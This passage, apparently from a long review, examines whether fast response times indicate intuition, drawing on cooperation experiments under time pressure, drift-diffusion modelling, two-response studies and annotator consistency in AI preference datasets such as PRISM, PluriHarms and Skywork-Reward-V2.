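Evans and colleagues then varied conflict and intuition separately, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. When they made people feel more torn, people took longer and chose more intermediate amounts. When they encouraged people to rely on intuition, people gave more but felt no less torn, and their choices became no more extreme. This suggests that a person can follow intuition and still feel torn, or deliberate and feel little conflict.

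Cognitive conflict during a choice is a poor guide to which response came first. Kieslich and Hilbig tracked people's mouse movements as they chose whether to cooperate, and found more conflict among those who refused than among those who cooperated. They inferred that cooperation was the default. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2015), in *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option*, objected that conflict can also come from successfully resisting an impulse, so the amount of conflict can't show whether a choice was reflexive or controlled.

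Observers also seem to treat speed as a sign of how strong a preference is. In experiments that Evans and Rand review, people who saw only how quickly someone had decided correctly expected fast decisions to be more extreme. They stopped expecting this when they could attribute the speed to an outside cause, such as time pressure. People also trusted someone more if they agreed to help without first looking at the cost than if they calculated first. So the popular distrust of quick decisions has exceptions, at least for generous decisions.

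### Fast mistakes that look like generosity

A fast choice can also be a mistake. In the standard public goods game, a player who wants to maximise their own earnings should give nothing, so any mistake looks like generosity. Someone who ignored the payoffs and picked a number between 0 and 40 at random would give 20 on average, close to the average contribution in the original study.

Recalde and colleagues changed the game so they could recognise some of the mistakes. They gave each player $10. In one version a player earned most by contributing $3, and in the other by contributing $7. In both versions, the group earned most when everyone contributed $9. A player who contributed less than the most profitable amount reduced their own earnings and everyone else's, which neither a selfish nor a generous person would want.

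Each version of the experiment had 80 students. Recalde and colleagues counted a decision as fast if it took less than the median time of 41.5 seconds. In the $3 version, fast players contributed more than slow ones ($5.54 against $4.56), which could suggest that generosity is intuitive. In the $7 version, fast players contributed less ($6.08 against $7.05). The fast players' averages hardly differed between the two versions, so many of them seem to have paid little attention to the payoffs. In all, 33 players contributed less than the most profitable amount, and about 73% of them were fast.

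Later rounds support this explanation. Recalde and colleagues had everyone, including people from variants of the experiment, play ten more times. Average contributions fell towards $3 in one version and rose towards $7 in the other. A generous impulse that wore off would explain the fall but not the rise.

Fast players could have made these mistakes with the same kind of thought process as slower players. In the drift-diffusion model, low caution, meaning a low decision boundary, would be enough to cause them. With a drift of 1, lowering the boundary from 2 to 0.5 raises the share of wrong choices from 2% to 27%.

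### What dual-process theorists reply

In a 2016 commentary responding to Krajbich and colleagues, Pennycook and colleagues agree that a researcher shouldn't call a response intuitive just because it was fast, a mistake that dual-process researchers call the labelling fallacy. But they object that Krajbich and colleagues discuss only theories that assign one answer to intuition and the other to deliberation. Many dual-process theories, including that of Evans and Stanovich, don't do this, though Pennycook and colleagues accept that such theories are not automatically immune from the criticism.

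They also argue that response times are useful when experimenters control the conflict in a question. De Neys and Glumicic (2008) used problems in which a statistic can contradict a stereotype. For example, a problem might give a 99.5% chance that Paul is a nurse, then describe him in a way that better fits the stereotype of a doctor. In one experiment, participants followed the stereotype 81% of the time. They took about 5 seconds longer to do so when the statistic contradicted it than when the two agreed. Because this compares the same kind of answer with and without a conflict, experimenters don't have to decide beforehand which answer is intuitive. People who followed the statistic also took longer when there was a conflict.

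Pennycook and colleagues explain the delay with a three-stage model. The problem first brings competing answers to mind, the person may then notice that the answers conflict, and noticing the conflict triggers deliberation. Pennycook and colleagues accept that an evidence-accumulation model such as the drift-diffusion model can also explain the delay, because evidence for one answer partly cancels evidence for the other and lowers the drift rate.

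The basic drift-diffusion model has trouble explaining another result. When the experimenters made the statistic less extreme, for instance by changing 995 lawyers and 5 engineers to 700 and 300, the conflict delayed stereotyped answers less, but people took just as long to give the statistical answer. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that more people failed to notice the milder conflict, while those who did notice it still had to override an equally strong stereotype. In the basic model, both answers to a given question take equally long on average, so anything that speeds up one should speed up the other by the same amount. Differences between people could break this rule, but the model would then need to account for them.

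The editorial *Personality and Cognition in Economic Decision Making* describes research on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. People responded faster to altered versions in which intuition and reasoning lead to the same answer, as dual-process theories predict. The evidence was mixed for questions about other common decision biases.

### One process or two

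Dual-process theory and the drift-diffusion model are compatible. *A dual-process diffusion model* (Alós-Ferrer, 2018) combines them. In this model, an intuitive and a deliberative process each accumulate evidence with their own drift, and chance determines which one produces the choice. The intuitive process has the stronger drift, so it is faster and more consistent.

Suppose intuition and deliberation each produce half of the choices, both have a boundary of 1, and the drift is 2 for intuition and 0.5 for deliberation. If both favour A, choices of A take 0.67 on average and choices of B take 0.90. If intuition favours B while deliberation still favours A, choices of A take 0.91 on average and choices of B take 0.58. So if A is the correct answer, mistakes are slower than correct choices when the processes agree and faster when they conflict.

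The averages of 0.67 and 0.90 match, to two decimal places, those in the earlier example about giving, where everyone used a single process but half the people leaned each way. Average times alone therefore can't show whether a dataset contains two kinds of process or two kinds of preference. An experimenter can learn more by adding or removing a conflict and checking whether errors become faster or slower, as the two-process model predicts.

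Forst and Glöckner's experiment with stocks and expert advice supported a single process. They compared models on choices, response times and confidence together, rather than on average times alone. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds on average and made the rational choice 87% of the time, compared with 9.2 seconds and 91% for the reflective group. The single-process model best fitted 59% of the participants, and the instructions had no significant effect on which model fitted a person best.

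People also decided faster when the experts' advice pointed more clearly to one stock, although the amount of advice was always the same. This is hard to explain if people worked through the advice step by step, as a deliberate calculation would require. The model also predicted response times better in the reflective group. If deliberation were a separate process, Forst and Glöckner would have expected the model to fit that group worse.

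Their results still don't show that intuition and deliberation are identical. Forst and Glöckner point out that they compared only a few models, none of them an evidence-accumulation model, and that tasks requiring effortful steps may involve other processes. A higher boundary could explain why the reflective group was slower and more accurate, but Forst and Glöckner would then have expected reflection to raise confidence too, and it didn't. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) also describes a possible two-process explanation, in which reflective people need less prompting to start deliberating and more evidence before they decide.

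Krajbich, Rand and Pennycook now agree that a short self-paced response time doesn't by itself make a choice intuitive. Researchers still disagree about whether deliberation is a separate process and whether people are generous by impulse. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* advises against firm conclusions about generosity, since several of the proposed explanations could be true at once. Krajbich and colleagues also leave room for a general bias towards giving. Their criticism applies to self-paced times, and they don't extend it to experiments that make some people hurry and others wait.

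## What happened when cooperation experiments imposed time limits

People who choose their own pace differ in many ways besides speed. A quick decider may have stronger preferences, more experience of similar games or less patience with instructions, and any of these could also affect how much that person gives. Observed response times therefore can't show that hurrying makes people give more. An experimenter who randomly makes some people hurry and others wait balances these differences across the two groups, apart from chance. If the hurried group then gives more, the instructions probably caused it. But this inference holds only when the two full groups are compared, and researchers have often compared only the people who obeyed the time limits.

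### The social heuristics hypothesis

The social heuristics hypothesis is Rand's explanation of why hurried people might give more. In *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014) propose that "strategies which are successful in daily life become automatized as intuitions".

Intuitions can therefore differ. Someone whose neighbours return favours will tend to cooperate by default, and someone who has learned that cooperation doesn't benefit them will tend to be selfish. Deliberation favours whatever serves a person's own interests in the current situation, which in an anonymous game played once means keeping the money. Making people rely more on intuition should therefore raise the average contribution, even though some people's first impulse is selfish. The hypothesis doesn't predict this rise in games where cooperating can also serve a person's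 own interests.

### The 2012 experiment

Rand, Greene and Nowak tested the idea with their four-player public goods game. They randomly assigned some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. People under time pressure gave more than people who had to wait, both among online workers and among college students in a laboratory. Among the students, the difference was 15.31 percent of the maximum contribution.

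That figure leaves out everyone who disobeyed the time instruction, and about half of the participants did not answer on time. With all the students included, those under time pressure gave 49.4% of their money and those who had to wait gave 40.8%. The difference of 8.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.84 to 19.00, so it could be due to chance. The difference among the online workers was also not significant once everyone was included, though Rand and colleagues found a significant difference when they combined the two experiments.

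### The replication in 21 laboratories

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the student version in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance, and the report includes every completed study regardless of its result. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the design.

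Participants received $4 or a similar sum in local currency. They read the rules and then chose a contribution with a slider on the next screen. Half saw a timer counting down from 10 and an instruction to decide as quickly as possible. The other half saw a timer counting up and an instruction to consider the decision carefully for at least 10 seconds.

The main analysis was intent-to-treat, which keeps everyone in their assigned group whether or not they followed the timing instructions. People under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. The difference in individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 points, about as much variation as chance alone would produce.

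Only 34.1% of the people under time pressure met the deadline, while 92.5% of those told to wait waited long enough. When Bouwmeester and colleagues kept only the people who had followed their timing instructions, as the original study did, those under pressure gave 10.37 points more than those who waited. The same data therefore reproduce or contradict the 2012 result depending on whether the people who answered late are included.

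### How leaving out late answers creates an effect

Suppose six people play under time pressure, and six others with the same habits have to wait. Suppose also that the time limits don't change how much anyone gives, but the naturally quick people are more generous.

| Participant | Contribution in either group | Time under pressure | Kept under pressure? | Time with delay | Kept with delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
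| Ana | $4 | 6 seconds | Yes | 13 seconds | Yes |
| Ben | $3 | 9 seconds | Yes | 16 seconds | Yes |
| Carla | $2 | 11 seconds | No | 20 seconds | Yes |
| Dev | $2 | 13 seconds | No | 24 seconds | Yes |
| Eva | $1 | 15 seconds | No | 28 seconds | Yes |
| Femi | $0 | 18 seconds | No | 33 seconds | Yes |

Both full groups give $2 on average. If a researcher removes the four people who missed the deadline (Carla, Dev, Eva and Femi), the average under pressure rises to $3.50, while the average with delay stays at $2. The apparent effect of $1.50 is selection bias, because it comes entirely from removing those four and keeping their counterparts in the other group. A developer who discards annotators' labels because of their response times could create the same kind of bias.

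Something similar seems to have happened in the Copenhagen laboratory. The 107 participants under time pressure gave 53.5% of their money on average, compared with 61.0% for those who had to wait. But the 42 who met the deadline gave 73.3%, so the 65 who missed it must have given about 41%. When participants who broke the timing rule were removed from both groups, those under pressure went from giving 7.5 points less than those who waited to giving 13.3 points more.

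Bouwmeester and colleagues note that the bias could vary with how appealing cooperation is in a given game. In the data from Krajbich and colleagues, for example, faster players gave less than slower ones when the return on giving was low. Removing slow players from such a game could therefore make time pressure seem to cause selfishness.

### Could time pressure still have had an effect?

An intent-to-treat analysis can miss a real effect if few people follow the instructions. In the Indian laboratory, people under time pressure took 41.1 seconds on average and people who had to wait took 42.5, so the experiment there hardly tested hurrying. But in the other 20 laboratories, the average was between 11 and 16 seconds under pressure and between 22 and 34 with delay, so many people who missed the deadline had still hurried.

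The results also limit how large an effect could be. Suppose the instructions matter only if they change whether a person answers within 10 seconds. Since 34.1% of people under pressure answered that quickly, compared with 7.5% of those told to wait, the instructions changed this for about 27% of people. If answering quickly made those people give 10.37 points more, the two full groups should have differed by about 2.8 points, which is above the top of the confidence interval, 1.86. An effect of up to about 7 points on those people would still fit the data.

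Bouwmeester and colleagues make a related argument. If time pressure really made the people who met the deadline more generous, it must have made the others less generous for the overall difference to be zero. On the social heuristics hypothesis, this would mean that those who answered late deliberated even more than people who were told to wait. The researchers accept that this is possible but consider selection bias the simplest explanation.

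Rand was pleased that the result among participants who obeyed the time limits matched the original, according to Medical Xpress' *Multilab replication project examines cooperation under time pressure* (2017). He accepted that the null result when all participants were included raised important questions about whether time pressure has any effect. He thought the results fitted both a real effect and selection bias, and he presented further analyses in favour of a real effect.

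Rand argued for leaving out disobedient participants partly because obedience was not correlated with the characteristics researchers had measured. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, in *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, reanalysed an earlier dataset of Rand's and found that the people who obeyed did differ from the rest. They add that even a perfect match on the measured characteristics wouldn't rule out unmeasured differences. In the invented example, Ana and Femi could be the same age and sex, have the same education, and still differ in some way that nobody had measured.

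### What the combined studies found

Experimenters have also tried to promote intuition without time limits. They have given people something to memorise while they decide, tired them out with an earlier task that demands self-control, asked them to recall a time when intuition served them well, or told them to follow their emotions. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand combined 67 studies with a total of 17,647 participants and found that promoting intuition increased cooperation, but only where acting selfishly always earned people the most. He found no sign that unpublished null results had distorted the average.

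Kvarven and colleagues later pooled data from 82 experiments, with 29,087 participants in total. They included most of the experiments in which Rand had found the effect, along with the 21 replications. Their main analysis included participants who had not obeyed the time limits.

| Meta-analysis | Method of promoting intuition | Participants included | Increase in cooperation (percentage points) |
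|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* | All methods | Obedient only | 6.1 |
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* | All methods | Everyone | 4.2 |
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* | Time pressure | Obedient only | 4.3 |
| *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* | Time pressure | Everyone | 1.3 |
| Kvarven and colleagues | All methods | Everyone | 2.2 |
| Kvarven and colleagues | Time pressure | Everyone | 0.6 |
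| Kvarven and colleagues | Instructions to follow emotion | Everyone | 15.5 |
| Kvarven and colleagues | All except instructions to follow emotion | Everyone | 1.0 |

The average of 2.2 points was statistically significant, but it combined very different results. Kvarven and colleagues estimated that 62% of the variation between experiments reflected real differences rather than chance. Most of these differences came from six experiments, with only 7% of the participants, in which researchers told people to rely on emotion rather than reason when dividing the money. Without these experiments, the average fell to 1.0 point, which was not significant (p = 0.076), and the share of variation due to real differences fell to 20%.

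Participants may have understood an instruction to follow their hearts as a request to be nice. It may also be that only these six experiments succeeded in promoting intuition, though the social heuristics hypothesis gave no reason to expect that. In the preregistered experiments alone, the average effect was 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

Rand (2019), in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, responded to an early version of this analysis with his own analysis of 91 experiments. He objected that Kvarven and colleagues had left out games in which players move one after another, and he attributed many null results to participants who disobeyed or misunderstood the instructions. In the published version, Kvarven and colleagues report that adding these games didn't change their conclusion, and that experiments with more obedient participants didn't find significantly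 larger effects. They found a significant positive effect when they counted only obedient participants, even without the six emotion experiments, but that analysis has the same selection problem as the original study.

Kvarven and colleagues calculated that a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out a very small effect of intuition on cooperation, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect from a deadline. Experiments on altruism, where people can give money away with no prospect of return, don't point to a general generous impulse either. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 22 of them, with more than 12,000 participants, and found an average effect of intuition on giving very close to zero.

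### Deadlines and close decisions

Even if time pressure reliably increases giving, intuition might not be the cause. In *Is fairness intuitive?*, Merkel and Lohse (2018) treat a deadline as lowering the boundary in the drift-diffusion model, which leads to more mistakes, especially among people with weak preferences.

Suppose 40% of people strongly prefer the generous option (a drift of 1.5) and 60% weakly prefer the selfish one (a drift of −0.5). With a boundary of 2, the basic model's formula gives 47% generous choices. If a deadline lowers everyone's boundary to 0.5, the share rises to 55%, although nobody has become more intuitive or changed their preference. Both groups choose against their preference more often, but the selfish group is larger and its error rate rises more. If instead 40% strongly prefer the selfish option and 60% weakly prefer the generous one, the same deadline lowers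 the share of generous choices from 53% to 45%.

A null result can therefore be misleading too, because a generous impulse and these mistakes could cancel each other out. Merkel and Lohse looked for games in which the two explanations lead to different predictions. They recruited 238 students in Heidelberg and first let 62 of them choose without a time limit. They used these choices and response times to estimate how many people preferred each option and which group had the stronger preference.

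The other students had to hurry or wait. In the dictator games, the group under ordinary pressure had 6 seconds to decide and the group under strong pressure had 4. Students who had to wait couldn't see the buttons until 6 seconds had passed. Anyone who missed a deadline risked losing the €3 fee for taking part. Students were late in only 2.5% of these decisions, so the experiment largely avoided the problem of participants disobeying the time limits.

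| Selfish option (self, other) | Equal option (self, other) | Chose equal with delay | Chose equal under pressure | Chose equal under strong pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €11, €0 | €1, €1 | 11% | 11% | 13% |
| €9, €0 | €3, €3 | 32% | 44% | 57% |
| €10, €1 | €6, €6 | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| €15, €2 | €11, €11 | 64% | 74% | 63% |

Two of the four games gave clear predictions. In the €9 game, when students had no time limit, a minority chose the equal split, and they decided faster than those who chose the selfish one. Either a fair impulse or a lower boundary should therefore raise the share of equal choices under time pressure. The share rose, and the increase was significant under strong pressure, but this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

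In the €10 game, the students without a time limit had split about evenly and chosen at similar speeds, so mistakes should cancel out and only a fair impulse should raise the share of fair choices. That share rose by 7 percentage points under ordinary pressure and 10 under strong pressure, but neither increase was statistically significant. Merkel and Lohse seem to overstate this result when they call it unambiguous evidence against the idea that fairness is intuitive. With just over 70 students in each of the two larger groups, the margin of error on the 7-point increase is about 16 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the original study's full groups.

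The students also played prisoner's dilemmas, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate and each always earns more by refusing. In the one game where both explanations clearly predicted more cooperation under time pressure, 41% of students cooperated when delayed, compared with 44% and 50% in the other two groups. The difference was again not significant. This counts somewhat against both explanations, but the groups were no larger than before.

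### From an average effect to a single answer

Even if a better experiment established that time limits affect annotators, it wouldn't show which annotators were affected. For example, a company might randomly give 100 annotators a short deadline and make another 100 wait, and find that 60 of the hurried annotators pick the friendlier of two answers, compared with 50 of the others. If the deadline never makes anyone less inclined towards the friendlier answer, about 50 of those 60 would have picked it anyway. The other 10 picked it because of the deadline, but the company can't tell which 10 they are. If the deadline can also push people the other way, it might have moved 30 annotators towards the friendlier answer and 20 away from it, which would produce the same totals. Random assignment reveals the average effect because each group shows roughly how the other would have chosen under its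 conditions, but nobody can observe what the same annotator would have done in the other group at the same moment.

The 10 annotators may not have followed an intuition either. They may have settled for less evidence, as in Merkel and Lohse's account, or misread an answer in their hurry. Recalde and colleagues found that misunderstanding is a serious possibility in public goods games too. In the replication, more than a third of participants failed the comprehension questions. Bouwmeester and colleagues still found no effect of time pressure when they excluded these people. But participants answered the questions after contributing, so if time pressure affected their answers, this exclusion could introduce selection bias as well.

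People who had to wait were also instructed to "carefully consider" their decision, which could have changed how they approached it even without a delay. The deadline applied only to the decision screen, and participants had already read the rules, so some may have decided before the clock started. Merkel and Lohse note that Myrseth and Wollbrant argue people can deliberate to some extent within any limit above 4 seconds. Most of the limits in these experiments were longer than that.

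Merkel and Lohse came closer to observing individual changes of mind. They had students choose under time pressure, then make the same choices again with a required wait before answering. If deliberation overrides a fair impulse, students should mostly switch from the equal option to the selfish one, and at similar rates in every game where they had first chosen equally. In the dictator games, most switches instead occurred where a student's other choices suggested that the student was nearly indifferent between the two options, and some students switched from selfish to equal. Students who had to wait both times also changed some of their answers.

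## Experiments that test whether an answer survives further thought

A researcher could test whether a judgment is considered by recording someone's answer, giving them time to think and any facts they lack, and asking again. Response times don't measure whether an answer would change, but they would still be useful if it was mainly the fast answers that people later changed.

Any such experiment has to allow for people changing their answers by chance. In the basic drift-diffusion model, someone who picks A with probability p gives the same answer on two independent occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)². The annotator who picks A 88% of the time would therefore give the same answer twice 79% of the time, and a different answer about one time in five, even without thinking harder or learning anything new.

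### A hurried answer followed by a free one

The two-response method takes a hurried and an unhurried answer from the same person. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, used it in seven studies of economic games. In one of them, 112 Hungarian students played a dictator game, repeatedly dividing 100 points (worth about a dollar) with a different anonymous stranger. A typical question asked whether they would rather keep 61 points or 51. Each question had four steps:

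1. The student saw a grid of nine squares, four of them marked with crosses, and had 2 seconds to memorise the pattern.
2. The two divisions appeared. The student had 4 seconds to give the first answer that came to mind, while still remembering the pattern.
3. The student rated how hard the decision had been and picked out the pattern from four alternatives.
4. The same question appeared again, with nothing to memorise and no time limit, and the student gave a final answer.

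The four-second deadline came from a test in which six other people took an average of 3.4 seconds to read the questions and click at random. It should therefore leave little time for anything except reading. Remembering the pattern takes up working memory that deliberation would need.

Bago and colleagues dropped the 9.6% of trials in which a student answered late or chose the wrong pattern. Dropping late answers does less harm here than in the cooperation experiments, because each hurried answer is paired with another from the same student and students missed the deadline in only 1.4% of trials.

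| | Final answer selfish | Final answer fair |
|---|---|---|
| First answer selfish | 42.8% | 8.8% |
| First answer fair | 7.6% | 39.6% |

About 82% of the answers stayed the same. If people had to overcome a selfish impulse to be fair, most of the final fair choices should have followed a selfish first answer, but only 18% did. If people had to overcome a generous impulse to be selfish, most of the final selfish choices should have followed a fair first answer, but only 15% did. Across the seven studies, which also included public goods and ultimatum games, Bago and colleagues found that whether people's final choice was fair or selfish, they had usually made the same choice in their first answer.

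Deliberation may not explain even the answers that changed. The changes in the two directions almost cancelled out, so the share of selfish answers moved only from 51.6% to 50.4%. Someone who picks their preferred division 91% of the time on both occasions would change about 16% of their answers by chance. A group that answered twice under the same pressure would show how much change to expect without further thought. Merkel and Lohse had a similar comparison group of students who had to wait both times, and those students still changed some of their answers.

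If answers shifted in one direction, that would be a better sign that the extra time mattered. But people might only have waited for more evidence once the deadline was gone, without switching to a different kind of thinking.

The method could also make answers look more stable than they are, because the students had answered the same question moments earlier and may have wanted to seem consistent. To check this, Bago and colleagues had 82 other students answer only once, with no deadline or pattern. These students made the selfish choice 43.4% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the final answers in the main study. The difference wasn't significant, and the researchers concluded that a wish for consistency hadn't distorted the results. But this check is weak, because the final answers were closer to the same students' hurried answers than to the answers of the people who chose once, as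 they would be if students wanted to seem consistent. Such a wish could also prevent equal numbers of changes in each direction, which would leave the averages unchanged.

The second answer may also have involved little extra thought. The students who chose once, at their own pace, took about 2.5 seconds on average, only half a second longer than the hurried answers took. Choosing between two pairs of numbers may not give people much to think about.

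### When intuition and deliberation agree

De Neys draws on results like these to argue against tying particular answers to intuition or deliberation. He criticises theories about questions on which the two are supposed to conflict. In moral dilemmas about killing one person to save five, for instance, the traditional account is that intuition leads people to refuse to kill and deliberation makes them willing to.

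There was reasonable older evidence for this division. In studies of logic, morality and cooperation, people who gave the supposedly deliberate answer tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. Imposing a deadline or a memory task often made these answers less common. De Neys objects that later studies often found little or no effect. For example, he cites Rand's 2019 analysis of cooperation, in which prosocial choices increased by an average of only 3.1 percentage points.

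Experiments using the two-response method raise a more direct objection, because people in them give the supposedly deliberate answer before they have had much chance to deliberate. This also happens in simpler tasks. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* describes experiments with the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word, such as "red" printed in blue. People who ended up with the correct answer had often already given it under time pressure and mental load, although psychologists usually assume that a correct answer requires deliberate control over the habit of reading the word.

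If the same holds for chatbot answers, many annotators who pick A in a hurry would pick it again after deliberating, and their snap reactions would also count as considered judgments. The method would be hard to apply to long texts, however, because reading two full pages takes minutes, and an annotator can weigh the answers while reading. A deadline long enough for reading would then leave plenty of time to deliberate.

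### Inferring intuition from the choice itself

People may also choose differently when they know an AI system will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, studied this in three experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. The participants responded to proposals, and some knew that their responses would train an AI, which would later respond to proposals from them or from other participants.

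Treiman and colleagues reasoned that these participants could reject unfair offers intuitively or accept them after deliberation. Accepting earns money immediately and teaches the AI to accept low offers, which benefits anyone who later makes proposals to it. The participants rejected unfair offers, which the researchers took as a sign that people may rely more on intuition when training AI.

The paper's abstract bases its claim about intuition on people's rejection of unfair offers, not on response times or the effect of a deadline. The experimenters varied what people knew about the training, but not how much they could deliberate. Inferring intuition from a choice resembles the disputed practice of inferring it from a fast answer. The inference is sound only if rejecting unfair offers is usually intuitive and accepting them is usually deliberate.

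The evidence on that point is mixed. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* cites several studies in which people rejected more offers when their mental resources were limited, and several in which they rejected fewer after a delay. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* also links rejection to emotion, citing research in which people in a bad mood rejected more unfair offers and people who had taken a benzodiazepine, a sedative, accepted more.

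Other experimenters came to different conclusions. In *Fairness requires deliberation*, 51 students responded to offers either quickly, following their gut feelings, or after careful thought. The researchers concluded that economic considerations come first and fairness takes deliberation. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, 204 students had to wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before responding, and the researchers concluded that the intuitive response depends on how unfair the offer is.

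Bago and colleagues' results are a problem for either rule. The researchers counted rejecting an unfair offer as the prosocial choice, because the player gives up money to punish selfishness, and found that people typically made both prosocial and selfish choices intuitively. If most people who accept an unfair offer would also have accepted it under pressure, a rejection is weak evidence of how someone reached the decision.

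Participants may have rejected offers as part of a plan. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, described similar behaviour as people giving up money to make AI fairer. Treiman said after that work that participants "seemed to have a motivation to train AI for fairness", according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Kool was more cautious and thought they might not have been considering future consequences at all. The participants' choices fit both explanations. An experimenter could learn more by having people respond under mental load and then again without it, both when they know they are training an AI and when they don't.

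The experiments still matter for human feedback because they suggest that people who know they are training an AI may choose differently from people who don't. An annotator's label could therefore differ from the choice the same person would make as an ordinary user, no matter how long they spent on either.

### Asking the same question again

Researchers can test stability more simply by repeating a comparison later, with no deadline or memory task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small repeat test in which participants favoured the same answer after three days in 68% of 75 comparisons. The questions came from participants' own ChatGPT histories, so they were judging answers to things they had wanted to know. They had also stated how strongly they preferred each answer.

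| Preference stated at first | Same answer favoured three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

Under both the Bradley–Terry and drift-diffusion models, stronger preferences should be more stable, and the 15-point gap is in that direction. But its margin of error is about 22 points either way, and that estimate treats the comparisons as independent even though only ten people made them.

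These rates may also be less bad than they look. Participants could answer that the two responses were "about the same", and did so in 18% of the judgments that passed the study's quality checks. If such an answer on the repeat counted as a failure to favour the same response, as the definition implies, people answering at random would have matched their earlier choice only about 41% of the time, not 50%. So even the slight preferences probably carried some information.

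The overall rate doesn't show that a third of the choices were careless. Leaving ties aside, a participant who thinks hard every time but picks the better answer 80% of the time on each occasion would agree with themselves in 68% of comparisons. A participant could also have a good reason to change their choice. For example, someone who asked for help with a job application may want a different kind of answer after sending it.

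An annotator who always clicks on the longer answer without reading either would pass every repeat test, so perfect agreement doesn't require thought. A careful annotator will often fail a repeat test when the two answers are almost equally good. To test whether fast choices are less stable, researchers would have to compare the response times of choices that lasted with those of choices that changed, among pairs with a similar difference in quality. Otherwise they might only rediscover that people choose more slowly and less consistently when the answers are close in quality.

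Ghafouri and colleagues tried to work out why ratings change. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs they found in PRISM, 44 involved exactly the same exchange, so no difference in wording could explain the change in score. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four groups:

| Explanation | Cases | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The annotator had no real preference but had to give a score |
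| Constructed preference | 14 | The annotator formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | The annotator misread or misunderstood the task |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The annotator held a real view that was still forming |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given months earlier. The three scores for the friendly greeting count as a non-attitude, while the two scores for the reply about Kanye West count as a constructed preference. In one artefact, a chatbot repeated the prompt back to the annotator, who scored this 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that the annotator hadn't read carefully before giving the 47.

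These labels are less certain than the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences by asking whether the content gives anyone a plausible reason to have a preference. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition. Two different scores alone can't show whether the annotator had no view, had two competing views or clicked in the wrong place.

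Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and reported that the same person's ratings of a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%). However, this figure includes four pairs in which they thought one prompt should be rated more harmful. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

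One annotator scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms at 100. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request sounds more like ordinary engineering, so the annotator may have read both attentively and still missed the danger in the second. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

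The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. The limits of the scale may explain part of this. If an annotator rates nearly everything between 90 and 100, their ratings can't differ by 15 points from one prompt to the next, so they will look consistent whether or not they think about each one.

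Consistency checks also miss disagreements about what the question means. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may give stable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that researchers need other methods to discover these disagreements, such as interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

### More information instead of more time

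Neither extra time nor a repeated question gives annotators facts they lack, such as whether it is safe to refreeze chicken.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how much annotators' access to information matters. The same annotators judged three sets of answer pairs, with a similar mix of tasks in each. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also had a language model's notes on the task, the qualities of a good answer and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed a strict protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants. They had to search the web when checking facts and have a model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

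The researchers then used the judgments to improve an existing reward model and measured its average score on a group of standard tests.

| What annotators could use | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotations | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes on the task and criteria as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

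The three sets weren't perfectly matched. Reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on them before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points, which could account for the gain of 0.4. But the full protocol's lead of 2.8 points over the most basic condition is too large to explain this way, so better-informed annotators seem to have produced more useful labels.

The comparison doesn't show whether information matters more than time, because annotators with search engines probably spent longer on each pair, and no group had extra time without extra help. An experimenter could separate the two by randomly assigning annotators to get an extra minute, a relevant search result, both, or neither. If annotators changed many choices after seeing the search result but few after only waiting, information would matter more.

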